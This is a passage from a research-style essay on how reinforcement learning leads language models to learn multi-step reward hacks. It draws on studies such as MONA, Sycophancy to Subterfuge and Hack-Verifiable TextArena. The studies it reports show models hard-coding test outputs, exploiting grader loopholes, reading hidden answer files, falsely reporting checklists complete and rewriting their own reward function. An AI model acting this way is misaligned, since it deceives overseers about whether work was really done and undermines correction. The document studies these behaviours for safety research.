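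Long sequences did little harm in this model because only the sum of the movements mattered. A later movement could make up for a bad first one, so many different sequences reached the target. An exploit is much harder to find if every step has to be right.

### The combination lock

The combination lock is a standard example of such a task in exploration theory. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the agent moves along a chain of states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the other ends the attempt. An agent that chooses at random reaches the end of a chain of length H with probability 1/2^H, which is about one in a thousand for 10 states and one in a million for 20.

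A learner that explores systematically doesn't need exponentially many attempts. It can return to each new state it reaches and try both actions there, so it needs at most about 2H attempts. *PC-PG* (2020) describes one such method, which maintains a collection of policies that together reach nearly every state. The paper tests it on a harder lock, where intermediate rewards favour dead ends. PPO opened this lock at length 2 but failed at greater lengths, while the systematic method succeeded at every length tested. GRPO, like PPO, samples from the current policy and has no built-in way to return to promising states.

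The same arithmetic applies to an exploit that needs several unusual actions. Suppose the policy takes each one with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, and each training step has 256 rollouts:

| Unusual actions needed | Chance per rollout | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | less than 1 step |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.6 steps |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 31 steps |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 625 steps |
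| 5 | 0.00003% | 12,500 steps |

The four-action exploit succeeds in 6.25 rollouts per million, so a 300-step run has a 38% chance of containing at least one success. Small changes in the starting policy matter much more for long exploits than for short ones. If the chance of each action doubles to 10%, a one-action exploit becomes twice as common, but the four-action exploit becomes 16 times as common and the average wait for its first success falls to 39 steps.

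Once a long exploit has begun to earn rewards, its length is a slight advantage. The one-logit model of the climb from rare to common extends to four actions if each has its own logit. A success then raises all four logits at once, and under plain policy-gradient training the exploit's overall probability p rises at a rate of

dp/dt = p² · Σ(1 − pᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability of each action. At 5% per action, the sum is 3.6. The exploit therefore climbs 3.6 times as fast, at first, as a one-action exploit with the same overall probability. But that overall probability is so low that the climb still takes far longer than any realistic run.

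Honest tasks show the same pattern. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Qu experimented with models that could perform every step but never sampled a whole solution. The unmodified model stalled near 10% accuracy in reinforcement learning, while a model that had first learned the correct derivation by imitation reached about 85%.

### When one plan produces every step

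The figures in the table are for a policy that takes each step by accident. A language model can instead form a plan early in a rollout, which makes all the later steps likely.

Suppose an exploit requires four actions, and researchers find each one in 5% of rollouts. If the actions are independent, the whole exploit occurs in 6.25 rollouts per million. If the same 5% of rollouts contain all four actions, because the model planned them together, the exploit occurs 8,000 times as often. Researchers therefore can't tell how often a model completes the exploit just by measuring how often it takes each step.

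A plan can affect training even if the model rarely forms it and often fails to carry it out. If a model forms a four-step plan in 1% of rollouts and completes each step with a probability of 80%, it completes the exploit in 0.41% of rollouts, or about once per training update if each update uses 250 rollouts. Longer plans are harder to complete if the model makes mistakes. A model that is 80% reliable at each step would complete a 20-step plan only 1.2% of the time, compared with 82% for a model that is 99% reliable. Models that are more reliable at long honest tasks should therefore also be able to complete longer exploits.

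Models don't always begin with a plan. In most of the early exploits that EleutherAI examined, the model stated no intention to cheat, although a model can plan without saying so. A model that has read about an exploit, like those in Golechha and colleagues' experiments, at least has a plan available.

### One advantage for the whole rollout

When training rewards only the final output, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves. *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that clipping can change a token's effect on the update, but this change does not reflect how much each turn contributed to the outcome.

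This coarse credit matters more for agents than for models that write a single answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, says an answer to an easy mathematics problem is typically about 500 tokens long. In one software engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per rollout. A 50-token passage that decides the outcome would make up 10% of the mathematics answer but only 0.04% of the agent's rollout. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Self-Credit*, average the update over all tokens in the group, so the passage also has proportionally less weight in the agent's update.

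The other tokens push the policy in random directions rather than consistently in the wrong one. Suppose an agent can run the full test suite or just one test, and the choice doesn't affect whether it succeeds. Over many rollouts, the positive and negative advantages for each option cancel out, but in any one batch they don't cancel exactly, so the update pushes the policy randomly towards one option or the other.

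In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) calculated how this noise affects training updates. They call a turn critical if the choice of action affects the distribution of final rewards, and routine if it does not. Decision density, ρ, is the fraction of turns that are critical. They compared GRPO-style credit with turn-by-turn credit based on each action's true effect, which gives routine turns no credit. For each method, they measured the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation of the updates. Under their assumptions, the advantage of turn-by-turn credit grows in proportion to 1/√ρ as routine turns are added to a fixed set of critical ones.

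They tested this in a simple environment where a small model has to choose the correct door at several points. Between these choices they inserted routine turns on which every option was equally good:

| Share of turns that are critical | Signal-to-noise ratio, turn credit relative to rollout credit | Training steps, rollout credit relative to turn credit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.30 | 1.02 |
| 1 in 51 | 17.41 | 2.14 |

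With 50 routine turns for each critical one, the relative signal-to-noise ratio rose 7.6-fold, close to the predicted factor of √51, or 7.1. But training with GRPO-style credit took only about twice as many steps as training with turn-by-turn credit. Even that difference overstates the advantage of turn-by-turn credit, because it doesn't count the extra rollouts used to estimate the value of each turn.

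Each extra action with a 5% chance of being taken multiplies the wait for a first success by 20, so a doubling is small by comparison. The main obstacle to learning a long exploit would then be completing it at all, rather than assigning credit afterwards. But Pernot and Retault did not test real language agents, and nobody has measured the decision density of those agents.

Experiments with language models suggest that coarse credit can also make training unstable. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) reports results for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on two puzzles, Sokoban and Sudoku, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. When every token received equal credit, GRPO often produced a useful policy partway through training and then lost it. Changing the token weights either prevented the late decline or helped the policy recover. An exploit could in principle appear and disappear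 in the same way, though these experiments measured only task success.

### What credit for each step changes

Many methods replace the single advantage with a separate one for each step. One way is to train a value function, which estimates how well a rollout is likely to end from its current point. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) defines this value as the probability of success given the rollout so far. A step's credit is then roughly how much it changes that probability.

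A policy that has partly learned the four-action exploit might get each action right half the time. If nothing else earns a reward, its chance of success starts at 6.25% and rises to 12.5% after the first correct action, then to 25%, 50% and 100%. The four actions therefore receive credits of 6.25, 12.5, 25 and 50 percentage points, and a routine turn between them receives none. If the policy gets the last action wrong, that action receives −50 points, while the first three keep their positive credit. GRPO would give the whole failed rollout the same negative advantage.

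Until some rollout succeeds, a value function fitted to the results will predict failure everywhere, so it can't shorten the wait for the first success. Giving rewards for individual steps can, if one of them happens to reward part of the exploit.

The order in which a policy learns the steps can also slow learning. *Structure Matters* (2024) discusses a constructed task on which the number of updates needed by ordinary softmax policy-gradient training grows exponentially with the length of the task. While the policy is still learning some decisions, the correct actions for others can become extremely unlikely. With a method that learns the last decision first and works backwards, the number of updates grows only polynomially.

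The same difficulty arises when an exploit's first step lowers the policy's chance of solving the task honestly. Suppose a policy solves 30% of its tasks honestly, but only 20% if it first spends time looking for the grader's files. If it completes the exploit in 5% of the rollouts where it looks, its overall success rate in those rollouts is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24%. This is below 30%, so training discourages the search even though the full exploit always works. Training favors the search only once the policy can complete the exploit in more than 12.5% of those rollouts.

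### A bug in Q*bert

A learning method can also avoid assigning credit to individual actions. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used an evolution strategy to train agents to play Atari games. In each round, the researchers made 798 copies of a neural network, added random noise to each copy's 1.7 million parameters and had each copy play one whole game. The next network was a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies.

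In Q\*bert, the player jumps between platforms to change their colour. One agent completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For reasons the team could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points. Another agent learned to bait an enemy into following it off the edge. It did this repeatedly, losing a life each time but earning enough points from the enemy's death to gain a new one.

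This method makes unusual actions depend on one another, as the steps of a plan do. Each copy always chose the action its network rated highest, so a copy with strange parameters behaved strangely for the whole game. An agent that adds independent randomness to each move would be less likely to produce a long, consistent series of odd moves. The team also left the game's scores unclipped. Some reinforcement learning methods cap scores, which would have hidden the size of the bonus.

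Still, the method did not find the bug reliably. Each of three training runs used 400 processors for 10 hours. Their final agents averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points, so apparently only one had learned to use the bug, and even that agent scored low in 22 of 30 test games. The comparison method, another evolution strategy that also evaluated agents on whole games, reached at most 12,775 points. A method without step-by-step credit can therefore learn a long exploit, but these results don't show that ordinary reinforcement learning would have missed it.

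The size of the exploit's reward had a limited effect on learning because the weights in the average depended only on rank. By the team's formula, the best copy received about 8% of the total weight, so a copy that scored a million points had no more influence on the next network than one that came first by a single point.

### Shortening the span of credit

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that credit assignment can decide whether a model learns an exploit. It defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy whose high return requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. Its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits each action only with its immediate reward. That reward can include an overseer's judgement of whether the action seems useful for the future, but the overseer must not base this judgement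 on what actually happens next.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a solution. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The main reward for the solution was the share of those tests it passed. Gemini could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests.

Suppose a set of thorough tests and a set of trivial tests are equally correct, and writing either set earns a reward of 0.1. The solution then earns 0.7 for passing 70% of the thorough tests, or 1 for passing all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with both rewards, which total 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones. MONA credits that step with only 0.1 in either case, so the reward does not favour trivial tests.

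Over ten runs with each method, models learned the exploit under ordinary training but not under MONA. After about 500 steps, the ordinary model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test used a list already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned a lower training reward but did better on independent tests. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both models had tried multi-step exploits during training, so the difference came from which actions received credit.

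A second experiment placed an agent in a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent was meant to push one box into the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. If the agent first blocked the camera with one box, it could push both boxes in and earn twice the reward. Episodes lasted up to 50 steps, and the experiment varied how many future steps counted towards each decision, from 1 to all 50.

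With a span of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the span grew, it blocked the camera more often. When the team added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer span to do the task at all, but at some spans it still performed well without using the exploit. The team then varied the number of boxes needed to block the camera from one to three. The more boxes the exploit required, the longer the span could be without the agent learning to block the camera.

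The team also started MONA training with a policy that always blocked the camera, to separate the effect of credit assignment from that of exploration. The policy unlearned the exploit and pushed in one box instead. It had been sampling the exploit constantly, so a lack of exploration can't explain the result.

Agents in ordinary training don't always learn a multi-step exploit, even when they sample it. In another experiment, which the team considered inconclusive, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They often tried this, and their rewards rose when they did, but they always went back to competitive bidding. The team blamed the learning set-up, which had much longer episodes and two agents changing at once.

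MONA also doesn't prevent one-step exploits. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a solution that only listed the expected output for each test. In a separate experiment, the team based approval on the results of letting a frozen model finish the task. Multi-step exploits returned because the outcome could then influence the credit for earlier steps. A shorter span of credit can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

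### Would an agent learn to seize its own reward?

The most extreme multi-step exploit would be for an agent to take control of the reward signal itself. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained by policy gradients will not generally come to value this signal for its own sake. Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a human presses a button to reward it. The argument has four main steps:

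1. Reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it.
2. Early in training, the robot's decisions are about rubbish, and it has never pressed the button.
3. Training therefore strengthens decisions about rubbish and not decisions about getting reward.
4. By the time the robot understands the button, it has other goals. Pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing at the expense of those goals, so it chooses not to.

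The first three steps match how policy-gradient training works, since it can reinforce only what the policy samples. Turner argues that mathematical guarantees that an agent will find the highest reward don't refute these steps, because the guarantees require much wider exploration than a real agent would do. Turner accepts that if a robot hit the button by accident early on, it would become more likely to hit it again, and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the consequences.

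One objection concerns the learning method. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, the main version of the camera experiment used value iteration, which calculates the best plan from the rules of the environment and so can find an exploit without having tried it. Turner's argument is about methods that learn from sampled behaviour, but these can learn exploits too. When Farquhar and colleagues used PPO in the same grid world, it also learned to block the camera, presumably because the world was small enough to explore by chance.

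A more serious objection is that language models know about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A model that has read about graders and training can decide to tamper with its reward, and if this works, training will reinforce the decision. This undermines the second step of the argument. Turner accepts this in a later essay and no longer claims that models can't think about reward early in training. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, partly because models may have learned from their training text that clever AI systems pursue reward.

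The fourth step is also open to doubt, since an agent might have other reasons to seize the button. Turner quotes Quintin Pope as saying that an AI might want to control the button to stop training from changing its values.

Turner's main reply is that people use "reward hacking" for two things. A model that hard-codes the answers to unit tests has found an unintended way to complete the task, and Turner says nearly all observed cases are like this. A model that values reward for its own sake would reliably choose a higher reward over completing the task. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce such a model. He would count the prediction as wrong if a trained model made that choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal.

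As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even after training meant to lead it in that direction. This suggests that the model had no strong desire for reward, but it is weaker evidence that training could not make tampering a habit. That rate is about 0.024%, or one attempt every 16 steps with 256 rollouts per step. The LeetCode exploit became dominant from a starting rate only about four times as high. Whatever the model's reasons for tampering, each success that earned an above-average reward would make the behaviour more likely.

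## Exploits learned in stages

The waiting times above assume that an exploit's propensity stays fixed until its first reward, but other things the policy learns in the meantime can change it. Suppose a model tries to rewrite its test file in 2% of rollouts but gets the edit right only once in 200 tries. The exploit then succeeds in 0.01% of rollouts, and with 256 rollouts per step the first success takes 39 steps on average. If, before the exploit is ever rewarded, the model learns from honest coding tasks to edit files well enough that half of its tries work, the exploit will succeed in 1% of rollouts, or two or three times per step.

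The stepping stone here is a skill that the exploit needs, but a milder exploit can also serve as one if it earns some reward. Many code graders set the reward to the fraction of tests passed, so a program that prints the expected output of one test in ten earns 0.1. If everything else in its group earns 0, GRPO reinforces that program as strongly as it would a full solution. Hard-coding becomes more common, and some later rollout may hard-code every test and earn 1. If both exploits appear in the same group of eight and the other six rollouts earn 0, the full exploit gets an advantage of 2.46 and the partial one gets −0.11, so GRPO reinforces the partial exploit only until the full one appears alongside it.

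A general disposition to look for exploits is a broader stepping stone, because it makes many exploits more likely at once. If a model goes from inspecting its grader in 0.1% of rollouts to 10%, it becomes 100 times as likely to find anything an inspection would reveal. The models of Khalifa and colleagues may have picked up such a disposition in a number game, where they learned to rewrite a checker before they began to hard-code answers on HumanEval. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites similar work by Taylor and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on many low-stakes hacks carried over to new kinds of hacking.

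### The order in which models learn honest skills

Most of the evidence on learning order comes from tasks without reward exploits. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, the number game that Khalifa and colleagues later adapted. They balanced the training puzzles so that no solution structure was much more common than another. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers, then sorted the solutions by structure.

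The models learned balanced expressions, which split the work into two equal halves, before lopsided ones. Among lopsided expressions, the hardest were those with the complicated part on the right. To write A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), a model has to commit to dividing A before it has worked out what to divide by. The table shows how often the 1.5B model's answers of each type were correct after training:

| Structure of the expression | Main operation is subtraction | Main operation is division |
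|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | 92% | 88% |
| Three on the left, one on the right | 81% | 77% |
| One on the left, three on the right | 73% | 61% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced a different order, so the puzzles alone don't explain this one.

In another run, the team removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern built on it. The 1.5B model learned them anyway, first the three-number pattern and then the longer ones. Before training, it could already write all of these patterns but almost never used them on a puzzle they would solve, so training mainly taught it when to use them.

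An exploit whose first step is rewarded only later, such as disabling a check before submitting, resembles the right-heavy expressions. This is only an analogy, since Park and colleagues studied arithmetic and, more briefly, theorem proving. Their held-out patterns are closer to an exploit that requires a skill, because the model combined parts that training had rewarded into something it had never practised.

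Studies disagree about how readily models learn to combine skills they already have. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine string operations it already knew. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model on chains of three to five algebra problems, each using the previous answer. Although the model could solve each problem separately, reinforcement learning improved its performance on these chains only when the fine-tuning data had included some two-problem chains. *OMEGA* (2025) also found that models trained on two mathematical skills, often to an accuracy above 69% on each, usually failed when a problem needed both.

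Coding skills seem to be easier to combine than mathematical ones. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Some training problems had a moving container and others had gravity, but none had both. The trained model solved 60–70% of the problems in several such combinations, up from almost none. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model can combine programs by merging modules, whereas the mathematics problems need new reasoning. Most exploits of coding graders use ordinary operations on files and functions, so they are probably easier to combine too, although no experiment here tested that.

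### Just beyond current ability

Models also have to learn skills from tasks of the right difficulty. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew what the models had seen. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems with different ranges of operation counts.

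Training on problems with 7 to 10 operations made the models more reliable but didn't let them solve anything new within 128 samples. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard to be useful for training. This dependence on difficulty may explain why studies of ordinary mathematics and coding tasks often find little new ability.

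GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group fails, which limits the learning of exploits as well as honest solutions. As a model improves, it should occasionally complete harder exploits too. A loophole that the starting model never managed to use in a test may therefore become usable halfway through the run.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data used a second, rarer setting for the stories. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to that setting when it appeared in none or 0.1% of the data, but succeeded at 1%, even on the longest problems. That share is close to the 1.2% of cheating examples that corrupted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but this may be a coincidence. The 1.2% is a share of fine-tuning examples rather than pretraining data, and the share needed presumably depends on the length of the run.

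The most direct evidence that the order of training problems affects how exploits are learned comes from Deng and colleagues. In their coding runs, arranging the same problems from easy to hard made hacking take over sooner. They also built a simulator that tracks how often each problem draws a correct answer, a hack or some other response, and used it to search for safer orderings. In real training runs, the orderings they found this way delayed the takeover by 96.6%. The cause is less clear, because easy problems may build skills that the exploit needs, but the order also changes how often honest attempts succeed when the exploit first appears.

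### Long plateaus and partial credit

Sun and colleagues ran a separate experiment on tasks that their model could not solve. They based the tasks on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen it. In one family of problems, the factory had to accept only tapes that contained a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

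GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because every rollout scored 0. The team then rewarded the model for the share of test cases it passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fully correct programs still below 0.01% of rollouts, but it had improved the model enough for pass-or-fail training to work. After the switch back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

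Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term for sudden learning long after progress seems to have stopped. The one-logit model predicts much the same curve without a moment of insight. Under plain policy-gradient training, a behaviour that starts at 0.01% spends 99% of its climbing time below 1%. With this experiment's 768 rollouts per step, a rate of 0.01% gives about one success every 13 steps, enough to sustain slow growth but too few to notice on a chart. The same arithmetic holds for exploits, so hundreds of steps with a flat hack rate are only weak evidence that the rate will stay flat.

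Training on related tasks could replace the partial credit, but only some related tasks worked. After some basic puzzles, the team trained one copy of the model to recognise patterns in the tape and another to treat the tape as a binary number, which was about equally difficult. The first copy went on to master the target problems, while the second stayed at a low success rate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead used a teacher's guidance on a few unsolved examples, which also gave some groups both successes and failures to learn from.

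When given partial credit on a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the model learned to pass a slightly larger share of tests but never wrote a fully correct program. Learning a partial exploit could similarly fail to lead to the full exploit if the full one requires something quite different.

### Box surfing

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, an older example, an unexpected trick appeared only after several simpler strategies. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents with PPO. At each time step, hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but got no reward for doing so.

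| Approximate number of games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers climb over the walls with ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |

The team had expected the locked ramps to be the final stage, but the seekers learned one more strategy, box surfing, which relied on a quirk of the simulation. An agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so if it held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. The hiders responded by learning to lock every box before building.

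Box surfing depended on the earlier stages in two ways. Seekers had to know how to climb ramps, and they needed a reason to surf. While the ramps were free, a seeker could carry one to the shelter and climb in, so surfing would have gained it little. The hiders' defence then made surfing worth more than the alternatives.

This account is plausible, but the team didn't test it by removing a stage. The closest evidence is that fewer stages appeared when they varied the environment less from game to game. Box surfing also exploited the physics rather than the reward, since a surfing seeker did find the hiders.

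### From flattery to reward tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) tried to lead language models from mild exploits to serious ones. The tasks began with flattering the user's political views and went on to praising bad poetry and falsely reporting that a safety checklist was complete. In a final task, on which they never trained, the models could rewrite the reward function in a mock copy of their own training code.

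After the curriculum, some models did so without having been taught to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but that neither retraining against the milder exploits nor harmlessness training eliminated it. The review also cautions that such a curriculum may not arise naturally. Turner cites this Anthropic experiment as evidence that models have no strong desire for reward.

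A follow-up shows more of what happened between the stages. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the curriculum with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, replacing the political questions with philosophical ones. For each task, they sampled answers, kept those with a high reward and trained the model to imitate them before moving on. In three runs the model had one attempt per rollout. In three others it had up to five, and after each low score it saw its reward and reflected on how to do better. Both methods had the same budget of output tokens for each task, and a run ended if it produced fewer than ten successes. The table gives the number of successes in each run:

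| Task | One attempt | Several attempts with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the user's philosophy | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Praise bad poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Misreport a checklist that warns of a later check | run ended, run ended, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Misreport a checklist without the warning | not reached, not reached, 342 | 78, 144, not reached |

The last row shows how much training in stages can raise an exploit's rate. Before any fine-tuning, gpt-4o-mini never succeeded at this task in 10,000 single attempts. After training on the three earlier tasks, one run succeeded 342 times within 100,000 output tokens, or about once every 300 tokens. But the last of those tasks was nearly identical to this one, so their similarity may explain most of the increase.

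Models moved from flattery to fraud much less reliably. Two of the single-attempt runs had learned to flatter the user and praise bad poems, yet produced fewer than ten false reports in a budget of 1.5 million tokens. Reflection helped models find more of the difficult exploits but led them to find fewer easy ones.

Without fine-tuning, the model never tampered with its reward, even when it could reflect on failed attempts. After the curriculum, it tampered very rarely in two of the three runs that had used reflection, and never in the single-attempt runs. In the test, it had only one attempt and no chance to reflect. With so few runs and only one model, this is weak evidence about how often such a sequence would occur in ordinary training. The tasks also gave the model no honest way to earn a high reward, though McKee-Reid and colleagues point out that a more realistic version of the original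 experiment gave similar results.

It is also unclear how the curriculum helped the model learn to tamper. The poetry and checklist tasks taught it to search folders and write values to files, skills needed for tampering, but they also repeatedly rewarded it for putting the score ahead of the request. A control group that practised the same file operations honestly would help separate these two explanations.

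### Learning what the grader accepts

Ordinary training against a flawed grader may itself teach a model the intermediate skills that lead to an exploit. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for abilities that develop before a model hacks often. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on about 3,200 competitive programming problems. The grader rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed in an incomplete set, and it had the same three loopholes that Golechha and colleagues used: an object equal to everything, an early exit and a file that alters the test report.

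At each checkpoint, the team showed the model a fixed set of problems with candidate solutions and asked whether each solution solved the problem, whether a limited grader would accept it, and whether there was a specific way it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The prompts did not reveal the test results or the rewards.

By the team's threshold, the model could judge correctness from about step 27, predict the grader's verdict from step 47 and explain how an exploit worked from step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

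Beigi and colleagues combined the three scores into one measure, the share of known hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on every question. It passed 35% some 40 steps before sustained hacking began. To check whether it added anything to the current hack rate, they grouped 200 earlier checkpoints by both. The cells show the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Hack rate now | Low combined score | Medium | High |
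|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that rarely hacked but understood the exploits later hacked more than a model that already hacked in 15–30% of rollouts without understanding them. Reading the model's reasoning during training would have given less warning than questioning it did, because about a third of the exploit knowledge it revealed under questioning did not appear in its reasoning.

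The forecast is impressive in this environment, but it doesn't prove that models must understand an exploit before they use it. In one of the team's examples, the model already submits an object equal to everything at step 40 and treats it as a correct solution. At step 80 it expresses doubt, and at step 140 it states that the program doesn't solve the problem but will pass. This fits EleutherAI's finding that early exploits often look accidental. The first rewarded hacks may have taught the model how the exploit works, and that understanding may then have made it hack more often.

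Other tests support the idea that this understanding helps cause the hacking. When the team removed the directions in the model's activations that corresponded to the three abilities, the hack rate fell by 26 points, while coding accuracy without the grader fell only from 61% to 59%. But the removal also caused more ordinary failures, so its effect was not limited to hacking. In another test, the team closed two of the three loopholes after hacking had begun. The model's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did.

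The team also switched a hacking model to an accurate grader for 80 steps. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the combined score hardly changed. When the flawed grader returned, sustained hacking resumed after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues attribute the speed to surviving knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the model was still hacking in 3% of rollouts, which is a high starting propensity. The fair comparison is with the time the first run took to climb from 3% to 25%, which must have been less than 164 steps.

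Larger models developed more of this understanding and hacked more. A 1.5B model reached a combined score of only 10% and a hack rate of 8%, compared with 62% and 48% for a 7B model and 78% and 65% for a 14B model. But models that understood an exploit did not always use it. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest combined score in these comparisons, 82%, but a hack rate of only 48%, perhaps because its earlier safety training discouraged hacking.

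### Finding an exploit within one context

A model can also learn an exploit in stages without any change to its weights if it remembers its earlier attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a benchmark that adds detectable exploits to text-based games. In one experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and kept a full memory of them. A file elsewhere on the computer contained the secret word, and the benchmark recorded a hack whenever an agent read it.

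GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the five models tested, found the file in at least some of their 20 series, often after playing several games. An agent that had read the file once almost always read it again in later games. Finding the file takes several steps, and an agent that remembers where it was can skip the search. This is a simpler explanation than Roth and colleagues' description of hacking as "addictive". In one case, Gemini reasoned that a file it had decrypted in the previous game might help in the new one.

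In single games, agents hacked less often as the team made the file harder to get to, either by burying it deeper among other folders or by encrypting it. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the file when the prompt gave its location and never did when they had to look for it. The prompt didn't forbid reading other files, so some of these agents may not have regarded reading this one as cheating.

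Discovery of this kind can affect training if each rollout contains several attempts, as in the reflection runs of McKee-Reid and colleagues. On the checklist task, gpt-4o-mini never found the exploit in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of rollouts when it could see its score and try again. The single-attempt rate is therefore below 0.03% with 95% confidence, which would give fewer than 0.08 exploits per step on average with 256 rollouts. A rate of 2% would give about five per step, although each rollout would be several attempts long.

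## Competition from the honest solution

The same model can learn to exploit a bonus on one task but not on another. Wang and colleagues added fixed bonuses to a language-model grader's score, including one for blessings and friendly closing phrases. The model began to exploit this bonus at step 68 when trained on health questions, but never did when trained on following instructions. It exploited another bonus, for a rigid three-part format, only when trained on following instructions, starting at step 301.

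A difference in propensity could explain some of this, since the model is more inclined to write friendly closings in health advice. But training also compares each response with the others in its group, so an exploit's advantage depends on how much reward the honest attempts receive.

### What the rest of the group earns

Suppose the grader accepts a share q of the responses in groups of eight. GRPO then gives each accepted response an advantage of

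√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

and each rejected response an advantage of −√(7q / (8(1 − q))). On hard prompts, q might be 0.2. An accepted response then gets √(7 × 0.8 / 1.6), or 1.87, and a rejected one gets −0.47. On easy prompts with q = 0.65, an accepted response gets √(7 × 0.35 / 5.2), or 0.69, and a rejected one gets −1.28. An accepted exploit is therefore worth 2.7 times as much on the hard prompts, and a rejected one costs about a third as much.

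Most exploits work only some of the time, so both numbers matter. The table gives the average advantage per use for exploits with different acceptance rates:

| Acceptance rate of the exploit | Hard prompts (q = 0.2) | Easy prompts (q = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.23 | −0.69 |
| 60% | +0.94 | −0.10 |
| 90% | +1.64 | +0.49 |

If the grader accepts an exploit 60% of the time on both hard and easy prompts, training would make the exploit more common on the hard prompts and less common on the easy ones.

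The imbalance grows as the honest task gets easier. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which nearly every response succeeds, so successes earn almost no advantage and the few failures receive large negative advantages. If seven of eight responses succeed, an exploit must be accepted more than 87.5% of the time to earn a positive advantage on average.

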